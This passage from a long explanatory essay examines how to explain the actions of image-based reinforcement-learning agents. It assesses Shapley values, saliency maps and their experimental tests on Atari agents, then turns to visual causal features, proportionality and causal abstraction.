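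As in the influenza example, a feature can affect a model without affecting the outcome in the world. Cheng and colleagues prove that a feature's average effect on the model is non-zero exactly when the feature is a direct cause of the outcome, but only under strict conditions. There must be no unobserved variables, the outcome must not affect any of the features, and the data's dependences must closely match the causal structure. The model must also reproduce the conditional probabilities exactly, and these are undefined for images that never occur. That is why F and G can both fit the strip perfectly even though pixel 3 affects only one of them.

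### From four pixels to 28,224

For an Atari agent with 28,224 inputs, the number of coalitions in the Shapley formula is

2^28,224 ≈ 10^8,496

Sampling random orders avoids computing the full sum but introduces some error, and it still produces the strange images. Halfway through a random order, half of the pixels come from one screen and half from another, so in Pong the policy's input would show two speckled balls and four speckled paddles.

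Even exact values would be hard to use. The shares of an action's probability add up to at most 1, so the average share can't exceed 1/28,224, or about 0.000035. If a coin covers 100 pixels and the policy treats them all alike, each pixel gets a hundredth of the coin's credit. The pixels of an object that fully determines the action may therefore each seem barely relevant. Adding up their shares would help, but this requires knowing which pixels belong together.

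Pixels also interact, and a single number per pixel can't describe how. Heskes and colleagues give the example of a network that outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. If all four combinations are equally likely, each input gets a Shapley value of 1/4 whenever the output is 1. These values don't show that changing the first input from 0 to 1 raises the output when the second input is 0 and lowers it when the second is 1. Such interactions are common in images, since a bright pixel may belong to a ball or a paddle depending on its neighbours.

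### Pixel changes that nobody would call reasons

Adversarial perturbations are changes to an input chosen to alter the output. Janzing and colleagues mention that image classifiers can fail badly after changes that look minor to people, and policies that act on images through similar networks share this weakness.

Simple arithmetic shows how it can happen. Suppose turning any one pixel from black to white changes the gap between two action scores by only 0.01, up or down, and that the effects add up. No single pixel then matters much. But if an attacker shifts all 28,224 inputs by one grey level out of 255, each in the direction that favours the other action, the gap changes by

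28,224 × 0.01 / 255 ≈ 1.1

That could easily be enough to change the action, though nobody looking at the screen would notice a difference.

On the interventionist definition, the shift caused the new action. Yet no one would say the agent's reason for going left was that thousands of pixels were one shade lighter or darker. The shift doesn't correspond to anything in the game, and it reveals nothing about how the agent responds to balls or paddles. So showing that some pixels caused an action doesn't show that they explain it, and a better explanation may need to cite features of the image, rather than pixels, as causes.

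### Shapley values for agents

Most Shapley methods made for reinforcement learning use a few meaningful features, such as coordinates or the squares of a board, rather than pixels. The choice of which quantity to divide among these features also matters. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) observe that earlier researchers had applied SHAP either to an agent's policy or to its value function, which predicts total future reward.

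Attributions for the value function may have nothing to do with the agent's behaviour. In one grid world, going north is best everywhere. An agent in the bottom row can expect a return of 8, compared with an average of 8.5, so the vertical coordinate gets an attribution of −0.5 for lowering the prediction. But the agent would go north even if it didn't know its coordinates, so its actual return would be 8 either way.

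Attributions for the policy do concern the action, but discrete actions, such as left and right, have no average. One therefore has to pick an action and divide its probability among the pixels, as in the strip calculations.

Beechey and colleagues' own method, SVERL-P, explains performance. It hides some features from the agent in one state, lets the agent act there as it would on average given the remaining features, and measures the change in return. For a simulated taxi that has yet to collect its passenger, knowing the destination lowers performance, because an agent that knows the destination but not the passenger's location is more likely to set off for the destination too early.

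The 2025 framework compares all three targets. In its main example, a car passes two road signs, each showing a direction and a distance. The first points right with 10 miles to go, but turning left would be just as quick. The second points left with 2 miles to go, and turning right would take the car off the map. Each turn gives a reward of −1, and arriving gives a reward of 10. The direction and the distance get equal credit throughout.

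| What the Shapley values divide | Each feature, first sign | Each feature, second sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of the turn taken | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Return the car achieves | 0 | 2.5 |
| Predicted return | −0.25 | 0.25 |

The same sign therefore has a positive, zero or negative effect depending on what one is explaining, and only the first row explains the action.

Even the first row is doubtful as a causal explanation. Beechey and colleagues describe the car as following the direction on the signs. They also calculate the credit if the car chooses at random whenever it can't see the direction. At the first sign, the direction then gets 0.5 and the distance gets 0. The distance gets half the credit in the table only because conditional averaging uses it to infer which sign the car is at. In this respect, it is like the unused x₂ in Janzing and colleagues' example.

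Later methods mostly keep conditional averaging or make it faster. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) explains actions by computing conditional Shapley values for a policy's output. *ReShap* (2026) also explains actions by attributing the policy's output to state features, and then derives a simpler substitute policy that people can read. In *BXRL*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) suggest adapting SVERL-P to explain a chosen pattern of behaviour instead of the return, but they haven't implemented this.

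Beechey and Şimşek (2025) achieve the largest gains in scale in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*. They train one network to predict what the agent would do with some features hidden and another to predict the Shapley values, for actions, returns or predictions. On a code-breaking game with 8 features and 53 states, where they could calculate the exact answers, the mean squared errors fell below 0.01. Their main experiments went up to 36 features and at least 2.8 × 10^11 states, and training converged there too, but they had no exact answers to compare with. They point out that a low training loss doesn't establish accuracy, because the second network learns to explain the first network's approximations.

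Thirty-six features is still far fewer than 28,224. In 2023, Beechey and colleagues warned that their values might be difficult to interpret with thousands of features, as in vision, and suggested attributing the result to groups of features. Dividing each 84 × 84 frame into squares of 12 × 12 pixels, and treating the same square in all four frames as one player, would leave 49 players and about 5.6 × 10^14 coalitions. Sampling would be more informative with this many coalitions, but the calculation would still require impossible images. If the strip's players are its left and right halves, comparing 0010 with 1000 still requires the images 0000 and 1010, and the halves still get ½ each under F, and 1 and 0 under G.

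## Do saliency maps show what an agent responds to?

A saliency map displays its scores as bright patches over the frame, and the viewer has to group the pixels into objects. Someone who sees a bright patch on the paddle in Pong may infer that the agent is watching its paddle, and that inference may be wrong.

### How the maps came to be used on agents

Early maps for game-playing agents used gradients. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found these hard to interpret and blurred small patches of the frame instead. Covering part of an image with a grey square can introduce misleading edges, whereas blurring a ball mainly makes its position less certain. They scored each location by

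S = ½ ‖z − z′‖²

where z is the list of action scores for the real frame and z′ is the list when that location is blurred. A second map did the same for the network's prediction of future reward. Other researchers later masked whole objects with the background colour, or built agents with attention layers, which weight different parts of the image and so provide a map of their own.

Greydanus and colleagues' Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent over 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent couldn't return. Just before this shot, the map was bright on the agent's own paddle and dark almost everywhere else, even on the ball. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that works because the game is deterministic, and that it had overfit to this opponent. They did not check this by changing the opponent. Another possible explanation is that the agent was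 tracking the ball from earlier frames, since it had a recurrent memory and they blurred only the newest frame.

They did run one test where they already knew the answer. They trained agents to copy an expert player and added "hint pixels" at the top of each frame that encoded the expert's most likely move. Control agents saw random values there. The two groups played alike, but their saliency maps were clearly different. Of 31 students who watched videos of one agent from each group, 35.5% picked the control agent as having the more robust strategy. With saliency maps added, 58.1% did. So a map can reveal a cause that sits in a fixed part of the screen and has no other role in the game, but most claims about agents concern things that are harder to isolate.

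### What viewers infer

Atrey and colleagues surveyed 90 papers that cited the main saliency methods. In 11 of them, they found 46 claims about agents that used saliency maps as evidence. All 46 treated the bright areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also explained the agent's behaviour. Only 3 had further experimental evidence. In one of these, researchers suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they put an extra pellet next to the route, and the agent left it uneaten. None of the eight claims from Greydanus and colleagues had such a test.

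Some of the claims could hardly be tested. One was that an agent playing Seaquest had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation would show this to be false. Atrey and colleagues therefore recommend stating such claims in a standard form: a particular thing on the screen is salient, which means that the agent has learned to represent something, which results in a particular behaviour. An experiment could then show any of these parts to be false.

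### Changing the game instead of the pixels

Atrey and colleagues sort interventions on images into three kinds by what changes besides the pixels. If the concept of interest is which side the coin is on, the strip provides an example of each kind.

| Intervention | Game state | Concept of interest | In the strip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distortion | Same | Same | Dim the bright pixel slightly |
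| Semantics-preserving | Changes | Same | Move the coin from position 1 to position 2 |
| Fat-hand | Changes | Changes | Move the coin from 1 to 3 to test the effect of its distance from the edge |

A fat-hand intervention is meant to test one thing but also changes another relevant thing. In the example, the coin changes sides, so we could learn nothing about distance from a change of action. The same move can be semantics-preserving for one concept and fat-handed for another.

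The blurs and masks used to make saliency maps mostly distort the image. If the network responds to one, it may be responding to the distortion itself, and it would not necessarily respond in the same way to a change in the ball or the bricks. This is a second reason to change the game state, in addition to the fact that the game could never draw the edited frames. Atrey and colleagues used ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets an experimenter set the position of every object. They trained agents for Breakout and for Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, and made gradient, blur and object maps for each. They reasoned that if an agent has learned to represent tunnels, a tunnel should stay about equally salient wherever they put it.

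### The tunnel, the score and the enemies

In Breakout, a player who opens a tunnel through the wall of bricks can send the ball through it and score quickly from above. Researchers often say that agents dig these tunnels on purpose, and in one frame the tunnel was highly salient. This suggested the first hypothesis, that the agent had learned to recognise a partly finished tunnel and hit the ball towards it. To test this, Atrey and colleagues mirrored the bricks, mirrored the whole scene, and shifted the bricks sideways. The tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. The paddle's position didn't explain this, because the maps were still lopsided when the researchers also moved the ball and paddle to the far left.

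This is evidence against the agent recognising tunnels wherever they appear. It might still aim at tunnels in the place where it usually digs them. Atrey and colleagues did not measure where the agent sent the ball in the altered games, so it may even have treated all tunnels alike without the maps showing it. The experiment tests the agent and the map together, so a negative result could be due to either.

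In Amidar, the on-screen score was often as salient as the player's character. The second hypothesis was that the agent used the score to tell where it was on a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways and followed the agent for up to 1,000 time steps. For each alteration, they correlated the change in reward with the change in the score's saliency, both measured relative to normal play.

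| Alteration to the displayed score | Correlation (object maps) |
| --- | --- |
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 |
| Set to a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 |
| Fixed at one value for the whole game | 0.041 |
| Started at 3,000 and lowered at every step | 0.119 |

Rewards differed from normal under all four, typically because the agent died early, but the saliency of the score over time hardly changed. Atrey and colleagues describe all but one of the correlations as insignificant, although their appendix gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. The discrepancy matters little, because successive time steps aren't independent and even a correlation of 0.274 accounts for less than 8% of the variance.

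The maps did, however, correctly identify the score as something the agent responded to, since changing the score changed how well the agent played. They didn't show which changes would make it play worse. The strip network has the same limitation. The gradient of h is identical in all four images, yet moving the coin to the other half reverses the action. Saliency measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the current image, and this sensitivity can stay constant while the output changes. The effect of changing the score therefore counts against using the score's brightness on the map to predict how the agent will play, but it supports the simpler claim that the score affects the agent's actions.

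The third hypothesis came from the impression that Amidar's enemies were more salient when they were close to the player, which suggested that the agent had learned to spot and avoid nearby enemies. In the object maps, saliency had little consistent relationship with distance, even in ordinary play. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies closer or further away, the correlations between saliency and distance for the five enemies were between −0.063 and 0.039, and none was significant.

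The difference between watching and intervening is clearer in the blur maps, which are in an appendix. In ordinary play, all five enemies were somewhat more salient when nearer, with correlations between salience and distance from −0.19 to −0.32. Under intervention, only one enemy had a significant correlation, of −0.126. The other four had fewer data points, so a weak effect could have gone unnoticed. The viewer's impression described these maps fairly well in ordinary play, but distance itself seems to have had little effect on salience.

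The agent may still have responded to enemies, either equally at every distance or only when they were next to the player, which a straight-line fit could miss. Testing this would require moving the enemies and recording the agent's actions instead of the saliency.

Three hypotheses about two games are too few to show how often saliency maps mislead people. All the agents were feed-forward networks trained with one algorithm, A2C, and Atrey and colleagues formed the hypotheses by watching them. The results don't refute what other researchers had claimed about other agents, such as the recurrent ones that Greydanus and colleagues studied. But they show that a natural reading of a map can fail a simple test, which researchers had applied to almost none of the published claims. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploration, as a source of hypotheses to test by experiment,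 but are not explanations in themselves.

Shi, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal-Spatial Causal Interpretations for Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call this verdict contentious. They object that the method doesn't work for recurrent agents, and that it judges maps by their fit with human concepts when the purpose of attribution is to find what the model relies on. Atrey and colleagues partly concede the first point, since an agent with memory may be affected by earlier interventions. The second point is a good defence of the maps, because a map can correctly show that the output is sensitive to certain pixels even if the network doesn't treat those pixels as a tunnel. But the map doesn't tell a viewer whether the network treats them as one.

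### Maps for the chosen action

Another response is to make the maps more specific. The score S adds up changes in the scores of all actions, including those the agent didn't take, and it can be positive even when the policy's behaviour stays the same. Networks usually turn action scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives the same probabilities when every score changes by the same amount. With four actions, raising each score by 1 gives S = ½ × 4 = 2 but doesn't change the agent's behaviour.

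Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, designed a method called SARFA to avoid this. It applies the softmax to the predicted value of each action and measures the drop, Δp, in the chosen action's share when part of the input is removed. It also computes K = 1/(1 + D), where D measures how much the removal changes the relative shares of the other actions. The saliency is the harmonic mean

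2KΔp / (K + Δp)

which is low if either K or Δp is low. In one chess position, removing the white queen makes every move about equally worse. Older methods mark the queen as important for the move played, while SARFA doesn't.

Puri and colleagues gave fifteen chess puzzles to forty players, with or without maps made from the moves of the chess program Stockfish.

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
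| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 s |
| Change in all action scores, or in predicted reward | 40.84% | 70.95 s |
| Change in the chosen action's value | 24.60% | 102.26 s |

Players did worse with either of the older maps than with no map, so a poorly focused map can hurt performance. SARFA's success is harder to interpret, because Stockfish usually finds the right move by searching ahead. A map that highlights the pieces relevant to that move will help a player whether or not it reflects how Stockfish chose it. SARFA also works by removing pieces, so it can't show that an empty square mattered, even though the absence of a piece can be a cause.

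Huber, Limmer and André (2021) compared five saliency-map methods in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, using 1,000 frames from each of four games. They replaced the network's weights with random ones, one layer after another, starting with the output layer. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change a great deal when this happens. The maps of Greydanus and colleagues changed relatively little when only the output layer was random, even though that layer influences the action most directly. Basing the maps on only the chosen action largely solved the problem.

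Huber and colleagues then took a completely obscured frame and uncovered it 84 pixels at a time, starting with the most salient. If a map is accurate, the network's preference for the original action should return quickly. When they obscured the frame in black, SARFA did best in three of the four games. When they used random noise, every method did poorly, and in two games a random map beat all five. The margins in those two games were tiny compared with the variation between frames, so the methods probably did about as well as chance there.

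Switching SARFA's perturbation from black to noise improved its results on the noise test but reduced them to roughly chance on the black test. So a perturbation map mainly shows how sensitive the agent is to the kind of perturbation used. The same problem arises in medical imaging. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, the results of such tests depend on the size of the altered regions and on what replaces them.

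### Masks trained to preserve actions or rewards

Shi and colleagues train a second network to mask as much of each frame as possible while the frozen policy still behaves as before, rather than perturbing one patch after another. They call the unmasked features causal. Their definition adapts Granger causality, in which a cause is something that helps to predict its effect. By that test alone, a falling barometer could count as a cause of storms. In their version, a feature causes the actions if the policy comes closer to the best possible actions with it than without it. A distraction that made the agent blunder would therefore not count, although it is a cause under the interventionist definition. In practice, the best actions are unknown, so they train the masking network to keep the policy's actions on the masked frames close to its actions on the full frames.

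In *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) train a mask so that the policy gets the same reward from the masked frame as from the full one. They argue that matching actions is the wrong goal because the mask may then keep details that make no difference to the result. For example, if a car avoids a collision equally well by moving left by 0.12 or by 0.15, the mask does not need to preserve the exact figure. Because the game's reward function cannot be differentiated, they treat choosing the mask as a separate reinforcement learning problem.

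One test of the masks let the agent see only what each method left visible. In the racing game Enduro, the agent scored 2,802 on average with the reward-based mask, 2,755 with a mask trained to match actions, 1,741 with a blur map and 820 with a gradient map. The pattern was similar in two other games. This comparison favours the trained masks, because they were trained to keep the policy working on masked frames. The masking network also sees the whole frame, so which parts it leaves visible could itself pass information to the policy.

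A driving simulator provided a better test. The action-matching mask highlighted all three lines on the road, while the reward-based mask usually highlighted only the white line on the right. Yang and colleagues then removed the lines from the road one at a time and averaged the results over 100 random seeds. The agent's return fell sharply without the right line, fell slightly without the left line, and stayed about the same without the yellow line in the middle.

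Yang and colleagues conclude that the action-matching mask wrongly highlighted the yellow line, but their own measurements suggest that the line did influence the steering. The masked policy reproduced the original actions less closely on roads without the line and more closely on roads with extra yellow lines. They also retrained the policy on roads with no yellow line and found that action matching still highlighted the line when it was present. They take this as proof of an error, since the new policy had never used the line. But training doesn't determine how a policy responds to unfamiliar inputs, so the policy may react to a line it has never seen. The reward-based mask shows what the agent needs in order to drive well, which can be less than what it responds to. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that action matching helps people predict an agent's actions, and they leave explicit causal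 analysis to future work.

### Maps checked against behaviour

The best recent evidence in favour of saliency maps comes from Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They accept much of the earlier criticism. They add up the saliency of all the pixels in each object, average it over a fixed set of 50 frames, and compare the averages between groups of agents, rather than interpreting individual frames by eye. They then change the environment to test whether the agents' behaviour differs as they would expect from those averages.

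In Breakout, agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN ended up with about 60% of their saliency on the bricks, compared with about 20% for agents trained with A2C and PPO. Beylier and colleagues then changed the colour of the bricks. The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost almost all of their reward at some stages of training, while the other agents played about as well as before. Changing the colour of the score display and the wall, which had little saliency, had no measurable effect on any of the agents. The high saliency on the bricks also appeared in maps made with three other methods.

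An intervention on the environment could have refuted this prediction about behaviour, but it didn't. The prediction is still coarse, and it was tested on ten agents per algorithm but only four algorithms, two on each side, so something else about DQN and QR-DQN could explain both the salient bricks and the sensitivity to colour. The new colours were also unfamiliar to the agents. The result shows only that some agents depend on how bricks look, not that they aim at tunnels. It does suggest that Atrey and colleagues' choice of A2C may have mattered, since a DQN agent might have responded more to changes in the bricks.

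A second experiment used Pong with two balls. In one version, the second ball had no effect on the reward. In another, the agent also earned reward for hitting it. Beylier and colleagues put 20 trained agents from each version through 100 trials in which the agent could reach either ball but not both. The agents mostly went for the ball that had been more salient, and swapping the balls' colours made no difference. Agents from the first version still sometimes went for the second ball, which had kept some of its saliency. The maps therefore mostly predicted which ball the agents would choose, which is closer to what viewers usually want from them.

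*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) builds a similar caution into a benchmark based on Crafter, an open-world survival game. A language model reads an explanation of a policy and must predict the policy's decision in an unseen state. The system that writes the explanations can use SHAP values and a tool that picks out important moments in an episode, but the benchmark treats both as potentially noisy. To verify a claim, the system may use only tools that run the policy on an altered state and record what it does.

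## When is a feature of the image a better cause than its pixels?

A saliency map shows which pixels matter, but the viewer still has to guess which feature of the image they belong to. We can instead define the feature by its effects, so that two images count as alike if they lead to the same behaviour. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) develops such a theory for anything that reacts to images, including people, animals, neurons and robots.

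### What an image predicts and what it causes

In their main example, a black-and-white image may contain a vertical bar, a horizontal bar, both or neither. A hidden variable H₁, which is on half the time, produces the vertical bar, and a second hidden variable, H₂, produces the horizontal bar. A particular behaviour is more likely when the image contains a horizontal bar, and also when H₁ is on. The vertical bar does not affect the behaviour, but it reveals that H₁ is on.

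Suppose the behaviour has a baseline probability of 0.1, a horizontal bar adds 0.5 and H₁ adds 0.3.

| Bars in the image | Probability of the behaviour when the image occurs by itself | Probability when an experimenter supplies the image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Vertical only | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Horizontal only | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.75 |

An image that an experimenter supplies carries no information about H₁, which is still on half the time and so adds 0.15 on average.

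The observational partition puts two images in the same class if the behaviour is equally likely when each occurs without intervention. The causal partition puts them in the same class if the behaviour is equally likely when an experimenter supplies each one, changing only the pixels. In this example, the observational partition has four classes and the causal partition has two. The visual cause is a variable with one value for each causal class, here whether there is a horizontal bar. The spurious correlate is a variable that distinguishes the observational classes within a causal class, here whether there is a vertical bar. Chalupka and colleagues prove that these two variables together contain all the information in the image about the behaviour, and that no more compact variable contains all of it.

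Whether a feature is a visual cause depends on the behaviour in question. The sight of a barometer's needle may well be the visual cause of someone packing an umbrella, even though the needle doesn't affect the weather.

### The Causal Coarsening Theorem

In the table, the causal partition merges observational classes but never splits one. The Causal Coarsening Theorem generalises this by showing that almost all models of this form that produce a given observational partition have a causal partition that coarsens it. The theorem assumes that the behaviour comes after the image and that the image doesn't depict it.

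This result greatly reduces the number of experiments needed, because if every image in an observational class has the same causal effect, testing one image from each class is enough. Chalupka and colleagues used this to label images containing bars and trained a small network to predict the causal class. They then searched for the smallest change to an image that should switch its class, tested whether the behaviour changed, and added the results to the training data. Almost 40% of the changes failed at first, but only about 6% did after twenty rounds. By then the method had learned to add or remove horizontal bars and leave the vertical ones alone. In a second experiment, they altered handwritten digits and asked people what they saw. The successful changes were larger than the network's initial changes, because people only see a different digit when whole strokes change.

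"Almost all" means all except a set of measure zero, so a model whose probabilities were chosen at random from a continuous range would have zero chance of being an exception. Exceptions do exist. Suppose the horizontal bar and H₁ each add 0.4 to the probability of the behaviour. That probability is then 0.5 both for an image with only a vertical bar and for one with only a horizontal bar, so the two images share an observational class. But when an experimenter supplies the images, the probability is 0.3 for the vertical bar and 0.7 for the horizontal bar. Chalupka and colleagues describe the two bars as equally correlated with the behaviour, which, taken exactly, would make their example an exception.

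The theorem is less reassuring for trained policies, because their probabilities are often exactly 0 or 1 and exact ties are common. Suppose that in ordinary play an agent's memory holds 0 whenever image A occurs and 1 whenever image B occurs. The agent goes left for A whatever its memory holds, but goes left for B only if its memory holds 1. It therefore goes left for both images in ordinary play, so they share an observational class. The agent would go right if it were given B while its memory held 0, and testing A alone would not reveal this.

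### Pixels constitute features

Chalupka and colleagues reject the idea of a causal chain from the pixels to the feature to the action, because pixels constitute a feature, as atoms constitute a table, and do not cause it. It must be possible to manipulate a cause and its effect independently, at least to some extent, and nobody can change a feature of an image without changing its pixels.

In the strip, an experimenter can change the image without moving the coin, or overwrite h without changing the image. But they can't move the bright pixel to the right half while leaving the image at 0100. So "the image was 0100" and "the bright pixel was on the left" describe the same cause at different levels of detail, rather than two causes that each contributed to the action.

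Because features share pixels, changing one may change another. For example, the visual cause might be the image's average brightness, and the spurious correlate might be whether the image contains a certain shape. Chalupka and colleagues therefore define intervening on the visual cause as switching to an image in which the visual cause has the desired value and the spurious correlate is unchanged, though sometimes no such image exists.

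### The visual cause of a policy's action

Chalupka and colleagues do not apply their theory to trained policies. The derivation that follows is not theirs, though it uses only their definitions.

A memoryless policy responds to an image in the same way whether the image occurs on its own or an experimenter supplies it. If the policy is also deterministic, two images belong to the same observational class exactly when they lead to the same action, and the same is true of causal classes. The two partitions are therefore identical, and there is no spurious correlate. The visual cause of going left is that the image is one of those for which the policy goes left, which only restates the policy.

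Only the causal partition is defined for images that never occur. Policies F and G agree on the four real images of the strip, so they divide those four in the same way. Their partitions of all sixteen possible images differ, because F goes right for five images and G for four.

A stochastic policy has the opposite problem, because its visual cause is usually just the image rather than just the action. Two images share a causal class only if the policy gives each action exactly the same probability for both. A network that goes left with probability 0.7001 for one image will probably do so with probability 0.7002 or 0.6893 for the next, so nearly every image gets a class of its own.

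### Choosing something in between

A more informative explanation splits the policy into two steps:

π(o) = g(h(o))

Here h summarises the image and g turns the summary into an action. In the strip network, h is the activation called h, and g maps its sign to an action. But h could also be the whole image, with g computing the action from it, or h could be the action itself, with g returning it unchanged. Any summary works as long as it never gives the same value to two images with different actions.

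A policy usually has many factorisations. For the four real images of the strip there are only four, not counting changes of label. For all sixteen images and policy F, there are 52 ways to divide the five images that lead right and 678,570 ways to divide the eleven that lead left, which makes more than 35 million factorisations. All of them fit the policy equally well, so choosing between them requires another criterion.

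One consideration is how many decisions a variable helps to explain. Suppose the strip agent also chooses its speed, running if the coin is at either end and walking if it is near the middle. Each of the four images then produces a different combination of direction and speed, so the visual cause of the combined action is the coin's exact position. It is more informative to split that position into the coin's side, which determines the direction, and its distance from the middle, which determines the speed. The shortest summary of the image that explains a single decision is always the action itself, but a summary that has to explain several decisions can't just repeat one of them.

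Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2016), in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, extended their theory to cases like this, where the response has several parts. They simulated 100 neurons, some of which responded to a horizontal bar with a pulse and to a vertical bar with a rhythm, each 80% of the time. From 10,000 images and the recorded responses, their algorithm recovered four causal classes, one for each combination of bars. These classes were unaffected by a strong rhythm in the other neurons that was unrelated to the images. Grouping the recordings by how they looked would have split the true classes in half.

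It also matters whether an experimenter can set the variable without running the policy. They can choose images with the coin on the left and test the prediction that the agent will go left. The same prediction about "images for which the policy goes left" can't fail, because the only way to find those images is to run the policy.

The network may or may not compute the variable. One network for the strip might compute h, while another might have a separate unit for each of the four positions and connect two of them to "left" and two to "right". Both move the agent to the coin's side, but only the first has an activation that represents the side before the action. Researchers can distinguish such networks by activation patching, which replaces activations in one run with those from another.

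These considerations can conflict. The side of the coin may explain many of a network's decisions even if the network never computes it. A network may also compute many quantities that don't explain anything a person wants to know.

### Proportionality

In a 1992 paper on mental causation, Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon trained to peck at red things and nothing else. Someone shows it something scarlet, and it pecks. The scarlet colour was enough to make it peck, but crimson would have worked too. Yablo argued that the redness is a better candidate for the cause because it is proportional to the effect, meaning that it includes what the peck required and no extra detail.

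James Woodward, who developed much of the interventionist account of causation, restated the idea in terms of variables. Ideally, we can tell from the values of the cause when the effect would have been different, and each value goes with a different effect. Four candidate causes in the strip example compare as follows.

| Variable | Can one value go with both actions? | Can different values go with the same action? |
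| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether pixel 1 is bright | Yes | Yes |
| The whole image | No | Yes |
| Whether there is a coin | Yes | No, since there always is one |
| The side of the coin | No | No |

By this standard, a feature is a better cause than its pixels when the policy treats many pixel patterns alike and the feature groups them in the same way. The pixels can be the better cause when the policy responds differently to images that share the feature. If the policy had a different action for each of the four images, the side of the coin would leave out differences that affect the action. Similarly, when a shift of one grey level across the whole screen changes an agent's action, the position of the ball can't explain the change because it stays the same.

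The more detailed claim, that the image 0100 caused the agent to go left, is still true. Proportionality is best understood as a standard for how informative a causal claim is.

Laura Franklin-Hall objected in 2016 that the standard depends too heavily on the choice of variables. If the pigeon's stimulus can only be scarlet or blue, then "scarlet" is perfectly proportional to the peck. Likewise, if the only images are 0100 and 0010, the whole image is as good a cause as the side of the coin. A reasonable reply is that the variable's values should cover every case of interest. For a policy, the images the environment can produce are a natural choice, and once 1000 and 0001 are included, the whole image is too detailed.

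The second part of her objection is harder to answer. If nothing restricts the variables, a more general variable can always count as more proportional, until the explanation is almost empty. For the pigeon, the most proportional cause is "whatever makes it peck". The visual cause of a policy has the same problem, because it is perfectly proportional to the action but only restates it. On the four real images, "the coin is on the left" and "the policy goes left for this image" pick out the same two images, so they are equally proportional. Proportionality can rule out variables that are too fine or too coarse, but choosing the coin requires the other considerations, such as the fact that someone can identify its side without running the policy.

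### One feature, many pixel patterns

Several images usually share a feature value, so an experimenter who sets the feature must choose among them. For example, 0010 and 0001 both show a coin on the right. The choice doesn't matter for a visual cause, because all images in a causal class have the same effect by definition. Chalupka and colleagues therefore let the experimenter use any of them.

A feature chosen for other reasons may have an ambiguous effect. Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, give the example of total cholesterol. It is the sum of two types, one of which raises the rate of heart disease while the other lowers it, so the effect of raising the total depends on which type went up. Most theories of causal abstraction avoid this problem by assuming that values with different downstream effects are never summarized in the same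 way, which Xia and Bareinboim call the abstract invariance condition. They point out that this condition is hard to verify in practice and often false when people simplify data without checking for it.

In Xia and Bareinboim's main example, two cheap insurance plans lead to approved claims with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, so "buying a cheap plan" has no single effect. They suggest treating the intervention as a random choice among the options that fit the description. If each plan is weighted by how often it is offered across two equally common companies, the probability of approval is 0.5. But the first company mostly offers the better plan and the second mostly offers the worse one, so the probability is 0.74 for the first company's customers and 0.26 for the second's.

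The same happens in the strip if the feature is whether the coin is at an end. Setting it to "yes" means supplying either 1000, which sends the agent left, or 0001, which sends it right. Averaged over the two, the agent goes left half the time, but that doesn't describe its response to either image. Such an average can help predict how often something will happen, but it is a poor explanation of a single action by a deterministic policy.

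### Intervening and summarising in either order

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more detailed one. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes it as a foundation for research on the inner workings of neural networks, and notes that researchers have also applied it to weather patterns and human brains. Its central condition comes from work by Rubenstein and colleagues in 2017. As *Causal Optimal Transport of Abstractions* (2023) puts it in words, intervening on the detailed model and then summarising must give the same result as summarising first and then intervening on the simple model. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write this as a single equation, which in slightly simpler notation is

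τ(Run(L after i)) = Run(H after ω(i))

L is the detailed model and H is the simple one. Run computes the values of all the variables in a model, and τ summarises the detailed values. The intervention i acts on L, and ω(i) is the matching intervention on H.

For the strip, let L contain the four pixels and the action, and let H contain only the coin's side and the action. If we replace the image 0100 with 0001 in L, the agent goes right, which we summarise as "coin on the right, agent goes right". If we instead summarise 0100 first, as "coin on the left", and then set the side to "right" in H, we get the same result. This holds for every swap among the four real images. If H contained "coin at an end" instead of the coin's side, no version of it could match L, because it would have to give the same action for 1000 and 0001, although the agent goes in opposite directions.

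When H contains only a feature of the image and the action, the condition again amounts to π(o) = g(h(o)). It is more demanding when H has variables that correspond to parts of the network. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task in which the input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or both differ and "no" if only one matches. A simple algorithm has one variable for whether the first pair matches and another for whether the second does, and then compares the two. They design a small network in which two units have equal activations exactly when the first pair matches, and two other units do the same for the second pair. Suppose only the first pair matches, so the answer is "no". If an experimenter replaces the activations of the second two units with those from a run in which the second pair matches, the algorithm predicts that the answer will change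 to "yes". The algorithm is an abstraction of the network only if all such predictions are correct.

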